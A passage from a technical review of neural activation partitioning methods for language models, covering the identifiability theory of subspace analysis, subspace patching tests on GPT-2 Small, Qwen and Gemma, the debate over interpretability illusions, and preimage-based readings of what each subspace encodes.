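Mixing a source's coordinates must not produce a coordinate with lower entropy than the weighted average of the original coordinates' entropies. Independent variables always satisfy this condition, so it holds across sources, but the coordinates within a source are dependent and may violate it. The condition holds for sources whose distribution is the same in every direction, and for two-dimensional sources whose distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. Three superposed features at 120 degrees to each other fit neither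 description, but the theorem might still apply to them because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Once the components are known, grouping them can reveal the sizes of the subspaces. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, linked any two components whose dependence exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a subspace. They tested this on three artificial datasets with 18 or 20 dimensions. With 20,000 samples, the highest threshold that gave the best result was on average 2 to 5 times the lowest, depending on the dataset, and the range of such thresholds widened with more samples. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, used a clustering algorithm to group the components and recovered ten sources with two to five dimensions each.

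NDM's merging resembles this grouping step, but it starts from 32-dimensional blocks and keeps adjusting the rotation between merges. Starting from single components would mean that subspace sizes no longer had to be multiples of 32, and each MI estimate would involve only two dimensions. However, GPT-2 Small would have 294,528 pairs to compare. The theorem also assumes whitened data, whereas NDM uses raw activations.

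### What pairwise tests miss

NDM measures dependence between two blocks at a time, but three blocks can be dependent even if every pair is independent. Suppose a model is given addition problems with random digits $a$ and $b$, and stores $a$, $b$ and the last digit of their sum in separate subspaces. Any two of these digits determine the third, but one alone gives no information about either of the others. The total correlation is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, but all three pairwise MIs are zero, so NDM would not merge any of the subspaces.

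Keeping the three digits apart may be better for someone interpreting the model, since they are sensible separate variables. The problem is more serious if the initial blocks split a single variable into three pieces that are pairwise independent but jointly dependent, because no pairwise test would merge them.

This difficulty doesn't arise in ordinary ICA. If the data are a mixture of independent single components, at most one of them Gaussian, then making the recovered components pairwise independent also makes them fully independent, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains. Póczos and colleagues warn that this doesn't extend to ISA, where methods that use only pairwise dependence can't solve some problems, although they often work well in practice.

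*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) also weakens the independence assumption for single components. It shows that pairwise mean independence is enough to identify them, and that no weaker form of independence is. Mean independence requires that knowing one component doesn't change the expected value of another, though it may change the other's spread. In the paper's simulations, imposing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse. The result is encouraging for real data, but it doesn't cover subspaces.

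### Which guarantees apply to NDM

If the activations at some layer consisted of exactly independent, irreducible, non-Gaussian groups in orthogonal subspaces, there would be only one correct partition by the uniqueness theorem, apart from the order of the subspaces and the choice of axes inside them. Any method that found fully independent, irreducible subspaces would therefore have found the right ones.

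The theorem doesn't guarantee that NDM would find this partition. The loss can be lower for a wrong split when groups differ in scale, gradient descent can get stuck, and the true sizes might not be multiples of 32. The separation theorem doesn't provide this guarantee either, because NDM doesn't search for single components.

When the groups are only approximately independent, the decomposition is no longer unique. Theis warns that if the group sizes are fixed and the groups are only made as independent as possible, the result depends on the measure of independence and on the algorithm. NDM's situation in a language model is much closer to this case than to the exact theory. To test how much this matters, one could train several rotations for the same layer from different starting points and measure how closely their subspaces coincide. Comparing the number and sizes of the subspaces isn't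 enough, because two partitions into 12 blocks can match in both and still divide the space in completely different ways.

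## Testing a partition by intervention

NDM uses only activations, so it could find nearly independent subspaces that the model doesn't use separately. To check this, Huang and Hahn changed the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how the output changed. They started with tasks for which other researchers had worked out what information GPT-2 Small uses, then moved to two larger models.

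### Patching one subspace

Subspace patching needs two inputs, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in one piece of information. First run the model on the corrupted input and save its activation at one layer and token. Then run it on the clean input and, at the same layer and token, replace the part of the activation in subspace $s$ with the saved part:

$$\bar h = h_{\text{clean}} + R_s^\top R_s\,(h_{\text{corrupted}} - h_{\text{clean}}).$$

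Here $R_s$ contains the rows of $R$ that belong to subspace $s$. The other subspaces keep their clean values, and the model continues from $\bar h$. For example, suppose there are two subspaces of two dimensions each, and the rotated activations are $(3, 4, 2, 1)$ for the clean input and $(0, 5, 7, 7)$ for the corrupted one. Patching the first subspace gives $(0, 5, 2, 1)$.

Suppose the inputs differ only in the previous token. If the partition gives that variable its own subspace, patching this subspace should change the output a lot, and patching any other should do almost nothing. If the partition splits the variable across several subspaces, many patches will have a modest effect. A good partition should therefore concentrate the effect in one subspace, the same one whatever the previous token is.

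### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Four of the tests use unfinished sentences about two people. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit behind it in 2022, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Early attention heads copy each name to the token after it, so "and" carries "Mary" and "went" carries "John".
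2. At the second "John", other heads use these copies to find the first "John" and record whether it was the first or second name in the sentence.
3. At the last token, a third set of heads collects this position, along with the name "John".
4. A final set uses both to avoid "John", and copies "Mary" instead.

The fifth test uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favor completions from 33 to 99. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that attention heads copy the "32" to the last token, where later MLP layers raise the probability of larger numbers.

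| Test | Information changed | Where the patch is applied | After layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | The tokens after the first two names | 4 |
| 2 | Position of the repeated name | The second "John" | 6 |
| 3 | Position of the repeated name | The last token | 8 |
| 4 | The repeated name itself | The last token | 8 |
| 5 | Last two digits of the starting year | The last token | 9 |

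For the first three tests, the corrupted sentence swaps the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). For the fourth, it exchanges the names throughout, so the repeated name is "Mary" but still comes second. For the fifth, it replaces 1732 with 1701.

Huang and Hahn patched at layers after the heads that write the information and before the heads that read it. If they had patched the previous token one layer earlier, a later head could have written the original back, and if they had patched it one layer later, some heads would already have read the original.

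In the first four tests, the effect of a patch is the drop in the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the correct name and the repeated one. In the fifth test, it is the drop in the total probability of valid years. Each effect is an average over 1,000 sentences.

### Measuring concentration

To summarize how unevenly the effects are spread, Huang and Hahn use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If patching subspace $s$ has the effect $\Delta_s$ and there are $S$ subspaces, the coefficient is

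$$G = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} |\Delta_s - \Delta_t|}{2S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Delta_s}.$$

Take four subspaces with effects of 10, 1, 1 and 0. The six pairs differ by 9, 9, 10, 0, 1 and 1, which adds up to 30. The formula counts every pair twice, so

$$G = \frac{2 \times 30}{2 \times 4 \times 12} = 0.625.$$

$G$ would be 0 if all four effects were equal and 0.75 if one subspace had the entire effect. As long as no effect is negative, the maximum for $S$ subspaces is $1 - 1/S$, or about 0.91 for 11 subspaces. After comparing several sets of effects with their coefficients, Huang and Hahn judged values above 0.6 satisfactory.

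A partition could score well just by having one huge subspace that holds most of the information, because larger subspaces can have larger effects even without any useful structure. When Huang and Hahn split the original axes into blocks for test 1, a 128-dimensional block had an effect of 0.39 and a 32-dimensional block had an effect of 0.07. The effects per dimension were similar, at 0.0030 and 0.0022. Huang and Hahn therefore also divide each effect by the subspace's dimension before computing the coefficient, which lowers the coefficient for this split from 0.33 to 0.05.

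Dividing by dimension can still give misleading results, because PCA can pack the directions of highest variance into a small block. That block would then have a large effect per dimension for every kind of information. A third version of the measure therefore divides each effect by the subspace's variance.

### How NDM scored

The comparison includes the original axes, a random rotation, two versions of PCA, and subspaces built by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The first PCA version gives the directions of highest variance to the smallest blocks, and the second gives them to the largest. Averaged over the five tests, the Gini coefficients were:

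| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SAE-derived | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, first version | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PCA, second version | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Original axes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NDM clearly beats PCA and the unlearned partitions. Its lead over the SAE-derived partition comes almost entirely from the two adjusted scores, since the raw scores are nearly tied. This suggests that the SAE-derived partition often concentrates the effect in a large subspace.

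The individual tests show the same pattern:

| Test | NDM: raw, per dimension, per variance | SAE-derived: raw, per dimension, per variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

Test 1 is the clearest success. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the logit difference by 3.60, while patching any other subspace changed it by at most 0.03. With the original axes, the 11 effects add up to only about 2.0. Spreading information about the previous token over many subspaces therefore reduces the total effect as well as dividing it, probably because the attention heads that read this information respond nonlinearly.

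In test 5, intervening on one 64-dimensional NDM subspace lowered the probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the next subspace. The variant of NDM that splits the space instead of merging blocks had a larger effect, 40.7 points, but in its largest subspace, which has 162 dimensions. The variant's raw coefficient was higher than NDM's (0.78 against 0.72), but its score per unit of variance was much lower (0.47 against 0.78).

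NDM scored lower than the SAE-derived subspaces on the raw effect in tests 3 and 4. In test 3, its strongest subspace had an effect of 2.31 and the next had 0.78, so the effect was still fairly concentrated. The strongest subspace has only 32 dimensions, but its activations have extremely large norms at end-of-text tokens. This gives it a high variance, which probably explains the low score of 0.38. The test 4 result is worse, because the raw score of 0.50 is below Huang and Hahn's own standard and means that information about the repeated name is split among several subspaces.

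The suite also provides little evidence about whether different kinds of information end up in different subspaces. Only layer 8 appears in two tests, so for the other layers the scores show that one kind of information is concentrated in a subspace, but not whether that subspace also holds other kinds.

### How much the settings matter

Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings, which had overall scores from 0.52 to 0.71, and picked the best one using the same five tests that they report. The 0.71 is therefore somewhat optimistic. However, the average over all 24 is about 0.63, and 22 of them beat the best SAE-derived partition, which was itself the best of 13 on these tests. Selection alone is thus unlikely to explain NDM's lead.

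The number of subspaces doesn't explain the gap either. The SAE-derived partition has fewer, which lowers its maximum possible coefficient, but another SAE-derived partition with 9 to 12 subspaces per layer also scored 0.56.

Longer training usually helped. Merging every 8,000 steps instead of every 4,000, which also delays the first merge, raised the score in 9 of 12 comparisons and lowered it in one. For the longer interval, Huang and Hahn also varied the distance measure and the text that supplied the activations:

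| Search number | Merging threshold | MiniPile, Euclidean | MiniPile, cosine | OpenWebText, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 16,384 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 81,920 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 81,920 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 409,600 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 409,600 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Within each column, a larger search number gave a better score. Euclidean distance was clearly better than cosine distance only at the largest search number. The choice of text mattered more. OpenWebText gave lower scores than MiniPile in every comparison, even though it resembles GPT-2's training data. The lower scores came from tests 2 to 5, and Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile is more diverse. If so, a partition of the same model depends partly on the texts used to find it.

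Huang and Hahn trained only one rotation per layer for each combination, so they have no estimate of how much the score varies between identical runs. A difference of 0.03 could be noise. They released their code and trained matrices, but no other group appears to have published a replication.

### Recalled knowledge against the text

No one has worked out comparably detailed circuits for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, so Huang and Hahn instead used prompts in which two sources of knowledge conflict. One prompt first states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can recall the true answer, "Physics", or copy "Literature" from the prompt.

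They corrupted these prompts in two ways:

- **Removing recalled knowledge:** They replaced both mentions of Max Planck with a made-up name. The model knows nothing about this person but can still copy the answer from the text.
- **Removing the link to the text:** They replaced only the first mention. The model can still recall Planck's field, but the false statement is now about someone else.

The prompts covered 552 prizewinners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, and each model could correctly recall every field for its prizewinners. Huang and Hahn patched the chosen subspace at every token because they didn't know which tokens mattered.

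Without patching, Qwen copied the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Patching the whole activation from the first corruption raised this to 100%, and patching it from the second made the model always give the recalled answer. Patching a single 256-dimensional subspace was enough to reproduce the first result, but patching it from the second corruption did not change the answers. Patching a 64-dimensional subspace had an effect only with the second corruption, which removed the link to the text. Some of Gemma's subspaces were similarly selective.

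This is better evidence of separation than the GPT-2 suite provides, because it tests two kinds of information in the same layer. The baselines, including Qwen's original axes, usually failed this test because subspaces that mattered under one corruption tended to matter under the other. Cutting along Qwen's original axes gives many blocks with low mutual information, so low mutual information is not enough to show that a model uses two subspaces for different purposes.

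Huang and Hahn do not claim that these subspaces store recalled or copied knowledge. A subspace might instead hold something that retrieval depends on, such as the person's name or the fact that it has appeared before. They also note that a good partition could contain subspaces that both mechanisms use, and that the two mechanisms may not be separate at every layer. The experiment covers only Nobel Prize winners, and Huang and Hahn chose the layer and merging settings after trying several. It therefore shows that such subspaces can be found, but not how common they are.

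### Can patching create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Their basic example has two dimensions. The horizontal component differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The vertical component would affect the output but is always zero on real inputs, so it is dormant.

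Suppose the clean activation is $(1, 0)$ and the corrupted one is $(-1, 0)$. We patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$:

$$\bar h = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \big(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Patching along the diagonal turns a difference along the disconnected axis into a value on the dormant axis. This changes the output, so the diagonal looks important, but in normal runs neither axis carries this information to the output.

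Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small by using distributed alignment search, the supervised method described earlier, to find directions that carry the position of the repeated name. They searched inside the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after it. The table gives the share of the normal logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name.

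| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the learned direction had a large effect, although patching the whole activation did not. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of this effect. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. Subspaces of 100 dimensions had the same problem. They advised patching the residual stream, which all information at a token must pass through, and confirming the result with other kinds of evidence.

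In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling this an illusion. They showed that the test of removing the disconnected part can also reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. In a small network that copies its input, patching such a direction changed the output from 1 to 5, as it should. After they removed the disconnected part, patching raised the output only to 1.8. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer as intended only about 4% of the time, compared with about 70% in the residual stream, and they concluded that the search had found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the logits by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Both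 groups agree that the residual-stream direction is meaningful.

Huang and Hahn argue that the objection doesn't undermine their tests because they looked for independent subspaces rather than large effects, patched the residual stream, and checked what the subspaces encode.

The first reason is the strongest. In the two-dimensional example, an activation's coordinates along the two diagonals are always equal, so each determines the other. NDM would also select the original axes, because the diagonals increase the sum of the neighbor distances by 41%. But this protection depends on how accurate the rotation is. An axis that is off by 5 degrees would still activate the dormant direction about 17% as strongly as the diagonal does.

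Later work supports this first reason and weakens the second. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that if the model responds approximately linearly, the effects of patching each orthogonal part of an activation separately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. Training that rewards larger effects favors such parts. In their experiments, distributed alignment search with its usual objective found parts with larger effects than the whole activation at most of the residual-stream sites they tested. By their standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues defended is inflated, since patching that direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole activation removed 123.6%.

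Patching the residual stream is therefore not a sufficient safeguard against inflated effects, and the method used to find the subspace matters more. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test NDM, but its loss does not depend on the model's output, so it cannot reward inflated effects. The choice among 24 settings did use patching effects, though this is much weaker selection than training on them.

The third reason helps least, because the diagonal in the example also distinguishes the two inputs. Someone who inspected what it encodes would find a clear meaning.

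The additivity result also suggests checking a partition for negative effects. In the two-dimensional example, patching the other diagonal gives $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0, -1)$, so the two effects have opposite signs. In a full partition, an illusory subspace should similarly produce negative effects in other subspaces. All 13 effects in test 5 are positive. In test 1, the raw coefficient was 0.89, whereas a large negative effect would have pushed it above its usual maximum of 0.91.

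For test 3, we can also roughly compare the strongest subspace with the whole activation. When Makelov and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the same layer and token, on similar sentences, the logit difference fell by a little over 4, judging by their figures. Patching NDM's strongest subspace lowered it by 2.31, so we see no sign of an inflated effect.

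## Reading what the recovered subspaces encode

Patching can confirm a guess about what a subspace holds, but the guess has to come first, because the two inputs must differ in the guessed content. Huang and Hahn also read the subspaces without a guess, by looking for other texts that produce nearly the same values in the same subspace. In GPT-2 Small, they could name the contents of 9 of the 11 subspaces after layer 4 and 9 of the 13 after layer 9.

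### Preimages

The procedure comes from *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that the same two researchers co-wrote. Suppose an activation encodes only that the subject of the sentence is John. Then "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce the same activation, so later layers can't use it to distinguish the two sentences. The activation carries the information that all the inputs producing it have in common.

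Different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, so the definition allows a small distance. For an activation $z$, the preimage is

$$\{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

A preimage also shows which information the model has dropped. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter appears in a string. At the position of that letter, the inputs in the preimage shared both the letter and the count. One layer later, at the colon where the model gives its answer, they still shared the count but the letters varied, so the model had passed on the count but little information about the letter.

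To find inputs for a preimage, they trained a second network to generate candidates from an activation, then ran each candidate through the original model to measure its distance. They tried this on the 26 attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified in the circuit for indirect object identification. Their interpretations differed from the earlier analysis for only three heads.

Huang and Hahn replaced the generator with a search. They ran GPT-2 Small on 2,000 texts from MiniPile and 2,000 prompts from the two tasks in their patching tests, which gave 1,178,970 activations at each of four layers. They then rotated these activations, cut them into blocks, and built a separate searchable index for each subspace. A query returns the stored activations whose cosine similarity to it,

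$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

is above 0.85, which means within about 32 degrees. One then reads the texts they came from and looks for what they share. A search is easier to set up than a generator, but it can only return texts that are already in the collection.

### Why the search works better in a subspace

Two activations are close in the whole space only if they agree on nearly everything. Suppose we want matches for the word "a" at position 118, after the word "under", in a text about software licences. Each text has only one token at position 118, and the task prompts are too short to have one, so at most 2,000 stored activations have the right position. If one token in 50 is "a", about 40 of those also have the right token. Hardly any of the 40 will follow "under", let alone in a text about licences. If we search each subspace separately, every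 "a" in the collection can match in one and every token near position 118 in another.

Huang and Hahn give a second reason, which is that a subspace with long vectors can drown out one with short vectors. Suppose two activations have parts of length 10 in subspace A and length 1 in subspace B. If they agree exactly in A and point in opposite directions in B, their overall cosine similarity is still

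$$\frac{100 - 1}{100 + 1} \approx 0.98.$$

They would land in the same preimage, and a reader would not learn from it what B encodes. An attention head may still read mostly from B, because each head works in its own small subspace.

### One token in four subspaces

One of the texts contains the words "copyrighted work under a different licence". These are the readings for three consecutive tokens in four of the subspaces after layer 4:

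| Token | Subspace with 96 dimensions | Subspace with 64 dimensions | Subspace with 32 dimensions | Another with 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "under" | Current token is "under" | Previous tokens are "copyrighted work" | Position is about 117 | Topic is software licences and permission |
| "a" | Current token is "a" | Previous token is "under" | Position is about 118 | Topic is licences and permission |
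| "different" | Current token is "different" | Previous token is "a" | Position is about 119 | Topic is software development |

Each subspace encoded the same kind of information in other texts. The position subspace gave positions of about 384 and 565 for tokens further along, and the topic subspace picked out descriptions of medical or physical processes in one case and online advertisements in another. When Huang and Hahn raised the cosine similarity threshold to 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, the position subspace returned only tokens at very similar positions, so the direction in this subspace seems to turn gradually as the text goes on.

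The reading of the previous-token subspace has independent support, because the same subspace accounted for almost the whole effect in the patching test for previous-token information. The other three readings have no matching patching test at this layer.

Two of the readings were less clear. For "under", few stored activations passed the threshold in the previous-token subspace, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.7. Some of the texts they then found had "work" just before the token and others had "COPYRIGHT", so they infer that the subspace holds both words. For "licence", they lowered the threshold in the current-token subspace to 0.75, and they suspect that this subspace holds a little more information than the current token.

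### The contents of layers 4 and 9

Huang and Hahn went through every subspace at two layers. The table gives the number of dimensions in each subspace:

| Contents | After layer 4 | After layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 | 128, 96, 96, 64, 32 |
| Repetition of the current token | 64 | none |
| Previous token | 64 | none |
| Induction output | none | 64 |
| Syntactic role | none | 64 |
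| Position in the text | 32 | 32 |
| Topic | 32 | 64 |
| Unexplained | 32, 32 | 32, 32, 32, 32 |

"Local context" means the current token and perhaps one or two before it. The five subspaces of this kind after layer 4 take up 512 of the 768 dimensions and differ only slightly. One of the 128-dimensional subspaces groups "John" with other first names in texts that mention several people, while the other responds to the exact name and ignores the earlier words. The first also treats some phrases as units. In "for a while", it encodes "for" at the first word, "a" at the second, and the whole phrase at the third.

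This overlap is hard to reconcile with the aim of finding independent subspaces. If two subspaces both identify the current token, each carries a lot of information about the other, and the procedure should have merged them. The upper limit on the mutual information estimate may partly explain why it didn't, because that limit could have kept the two 128-dimensional subspaces from ever merging. The five subspaces could be pieces of one large variable that the procedure failed to put back together.

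After layer 9, the local-context subspaces take up fewer dimensions (416) and tend to cover a longer stretch of text, such as a clause. No subspace is devoted to the previous token any more. That information may still be present as part of the longer context, since the inventory lists only what dominates each subspace.

The induction subspace holds the output of a copying mechanism. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "A", certain attention heads retrieve "B" as a likely continuation. Patching had already identified this subspace as the one carrying the starting year of an event. In ordinary text, Huang and Hahn found that it also holds copied word fragments such as "ant", and sometimes a blend of candidates, such as "activities" and "performance" after the word "the". The preimages suggest that years are just one of the things this subspace can hold, whereas patching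 alone would have suggested that it was specifically for years.

The syntactic subspace groups tokens by their role in the sentence, such as being the subject, starting a clause or ending one. The researchers add that these groups don't necessarily match the categories of human grammar.

### Subspaces whose contents depend on the input

If the current token is fairly rare and has appeared before in the text, the repetition subspace after layer 4 groups it with other repeated tokens, whatever they are. This happens with "water" in a text that uses the word many times. If the token is common or new to the text, the subspace groups activations by the token itself, as it does for "above" and for an unrepeated "ac".

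A reader can easily miss a pattern like this because the earlier occurrences may be hundreds of tokens back. Huang and Hahn therefore scored how much each earlier token contributes to the similarity between an activation and the query. They scaled the model's initial activations from 10% to 100% in ten steps, kept the attention weights fixed, and averaged the gradient of the similarity with respect to each token. The scores helped here, but Huang and Hahn warn that such scores are usually too concentrated on the most recent token.

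They offer two explanations for the double role. The subspace may encode the current token by default, with the repetition signal overwriting it when it occurs. Or the rotation may have mixed two subspaces that should be separate. The first explanation fits the idea of a feature group surprisingly well, since "this token is a repeat" and "this token is a new *ac*" can never both be true. A method that looks for mutually exclusive features could then correctly keep them together, even though people wouldn't describe the result as one variable.

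The contents of one subspace after layer 6 also vary with the input. Patching showed that it carries the position of the repeated name, and in ordinary text it can hold the output of induction. The two published examples show this clearly, but Huang and Hahn say they picked them on purpose. In many other cases, no induction is taking place and the subspace mostly reflects the current token, or too few stored activations are similar enough to interpret what it encodes.

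### Subspaces that resist reading

In one of the two unexplained subspaces after layer 4, almost all activations point in a similar direction. Their lengths are mostly between about 10 and 50 in the published examples. The length is almost always small in the middle of a multi-token word, and it reaches about 2,000 at the end-of-text token. Huang and Hahn found no pattern that explains the rest of the variation. The other unexplained subspace has the same tendency to a lesser degree, as does one of the four after layer 9.

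One might conclude that such a subspace holds very little, as Huang and colleagues did in a similar case, using a model that adds three-digit numbers. At the plus sign, the nearest matches for one activation all began with the same two digits, which suggested that the activation recorded them. But even the two most different activations at that position differed by less than 2% of an activation's length, and replacing the activation with its average had almost no effect on the model's answers. The shared digits were therefore not evidence that the activation recorded them.

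After layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 32-dimensional subspace also has nearly all its activations in one direction, yet patching it had the largest effect of any subspace in the test on the position of the repeated name, so the same conclusion would be wrong here. Huang and Hahn suggest that this subspace carries a more general signal, perhaps one that makes later heads ignore some part of the text.

The similarity measure may obscure what a subspace encodes. Cosine similarity ignores length, and a large component shared by all activations makes it insensitive to smaller differences. For example, the vectors $(30, 6)$ and $(30, -6)$ have opposite second coordinates, but their cosine similarity is 0.92, so each is in the other's preimage. If the second coordinate recorded whether a name came first or second, patching would detect it and this search would not. Subtracting the average activation before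 the search, or using Euclidean distance, would test this explanation. Besides oblique storage, the researchers mention too little training and variables that are hard to recognize from the input as possible explanations.

### Recalled knowledge in Qwen

Huang and Hahn also read subspaces 2 and 6 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the largest and second-largest effects in the patching test that removed recalled knowledge. For these readings, they supplemented the MiniPile texts with examples built from 250 pairs of Nobel Prize winners. All the statements in the published examples are true.

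Subspace 2 encodes information about the name the model is currently reading. After a first name alone, the preimage contains other first names and incomplete names. Once the name identifies a person, the preimage contains names of people in the same field, such as other economists. Subspace 6 can hold information about someone mentioned earlier. At "Kenneth", which doesn't yet identify anyone, it still holds "Literature", the field of the previous prizewinner. It also does so at ordinary tokens such as "Nobel", "Prize" and the period.

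From this they propose a sequence of steps. When the model has processed enough of a name, an MLP layer retrieves information about the person and writes it to subspace 2. Attention heads then copy this information to other tokens, into a subspace like subspace 6 at a later layer. The process probably repeats over several middle layers, so subspace 6 at this layer would receive information retrieved in earlier layers.

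This is a hypothesis, and the researchers call for more rigorous experiments. Since the statements are true, "Literature" could be either a fact the model recalled or a word it copied from the previous sentence. The patching result favors recall, because subspace 6 had an effect when only the names changed, not the stated field. But the readings are weaker than those for GPT-2 Small, because subspace 2 needed a threshold of 0.7 and some preimages in subspace 6 had no clear theme. A direct test would patch subspace 2 at the end of a name and check whether the contents of the later subspace change at the tokens that follow.

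### How much weight the readings can bear

Lowering a threshold can be acceptable when it only makes the reading coarser, as it did in the addition model. Huang and colleagues read an activation from the problem 550 + 737 at several thresholds. At the strictest, all the matches had 5 as the first digit of the first number and 7 as the first digit of the second. At a looser threshold the two digits could swap places, and at a still looser one only the 5 remained.

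The risk is greater with a fixed collection of texts. If few activations pass the threshold, the reader has only a handful of nearest matches to interpret, which is what went wrong at the plus sign. A reader who lowers the threshold until a theme appears may find one by chance. The task prompts create the opposite problem. Because they come from templates, a query from one will find many near-copies, and its preimage will look cleaner than that of a query from ordinary text.

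Huang and Hahn interpreted the examples themselves. They report that preimages are interpretable most of the time but give no count, although they published a web application where others can look up more examples. All their readings come from the partition that scored best in the patching tests, so they have no readings of random subspaces for comparison. This lack of comparison matters most for the readings about local context. The current token probably influences so much of an early activation that even a random 96-dimensional subspace might group activations by it. A random subspace is much less likely to isolate the position, or the previous token with almost no trace of the current one. The readings of these small, specific subspaces are therefore better evidence for the partition than the readings of the subspaces that cover most of the space.

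Another method that needs no labels has had a more systematic check. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with its own 10-dimensional subspace. They describe an activation $h$ in region $k$ as

$$h \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the center of the region, the columns of $W_k$ span its subspace, and $z$ gives the position within it. This is not a partition in the sense used here. The subspaces aren't orthogonal to each other, and an activation is described mainly by one region instead of having a part in every subspace.

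Some regions are narrow and follow a single token, such as "National", with directions inside the region that separate sports leagues from government committees. Others are broad and follow a topic, such as film genres. Regions in Gemma became mostly narrow as their number grew, while those in Llama stayed mostly broad even with 32,000. Two quite different methods therefore both find tokens and topics, though in different models. A partition gives "a" in a text about licences both a token part and a topic part, whereas with regions, either the token or the topic tends to determine which region it falls in, and the other can appear only as variation within that region.

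Shafran and colleagues labeled the regions with a language model and validated its labels against those of graduate students. To judge the position within a region, annotators compared an activation's nearest neighbors with the points farthest from it. They counted the position as interpretable only if the neighbors shared a concept absent or much weaker in the distant points. In a sample of 50 activations, an average of 96% of each activation's description, weighted by size, was interpretable. The figure for sparse autoencoders was 29%, but there the criterion was whether an existing description of each feature related to the text. The comparison with distant points would work equally well for the subspaces of a partition and would guard against themes common to the whole collection.

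## Choosing between a partition and an overcomplete dictionary

Suppose a token follows "John" and we want GPT-2 Small to process it as if it followed "Mary". Huang and Hahn use this case to explain how patching a partition differs from patching an SAE. The SAE might have one feature for "previous token is John" and another for "previous token is Mary". If an active feature has a coefficient of 5, we can get four results:

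| Patch | John feature | Mary feature | Previous token, according to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | John |
| Mary feature only | 5 | 5 | John and Mary |
| John feature only | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Both features | 0 | 5 | Mary |

Only the last row is the change we wanted, and making it requires knowing that the two features are alternatives. An SAE doesn't identify which features are alternatives, because its dictionary is only a list of directions, and many other features are active at the same token. Patching every feature that differs between the two sentences would replace nearly the whole activation, so it wouldn't isolate the previous token from anything else that changed. The John feature also doesn't help with sentences about other people, so a test on many names would need a new pair of features for each.

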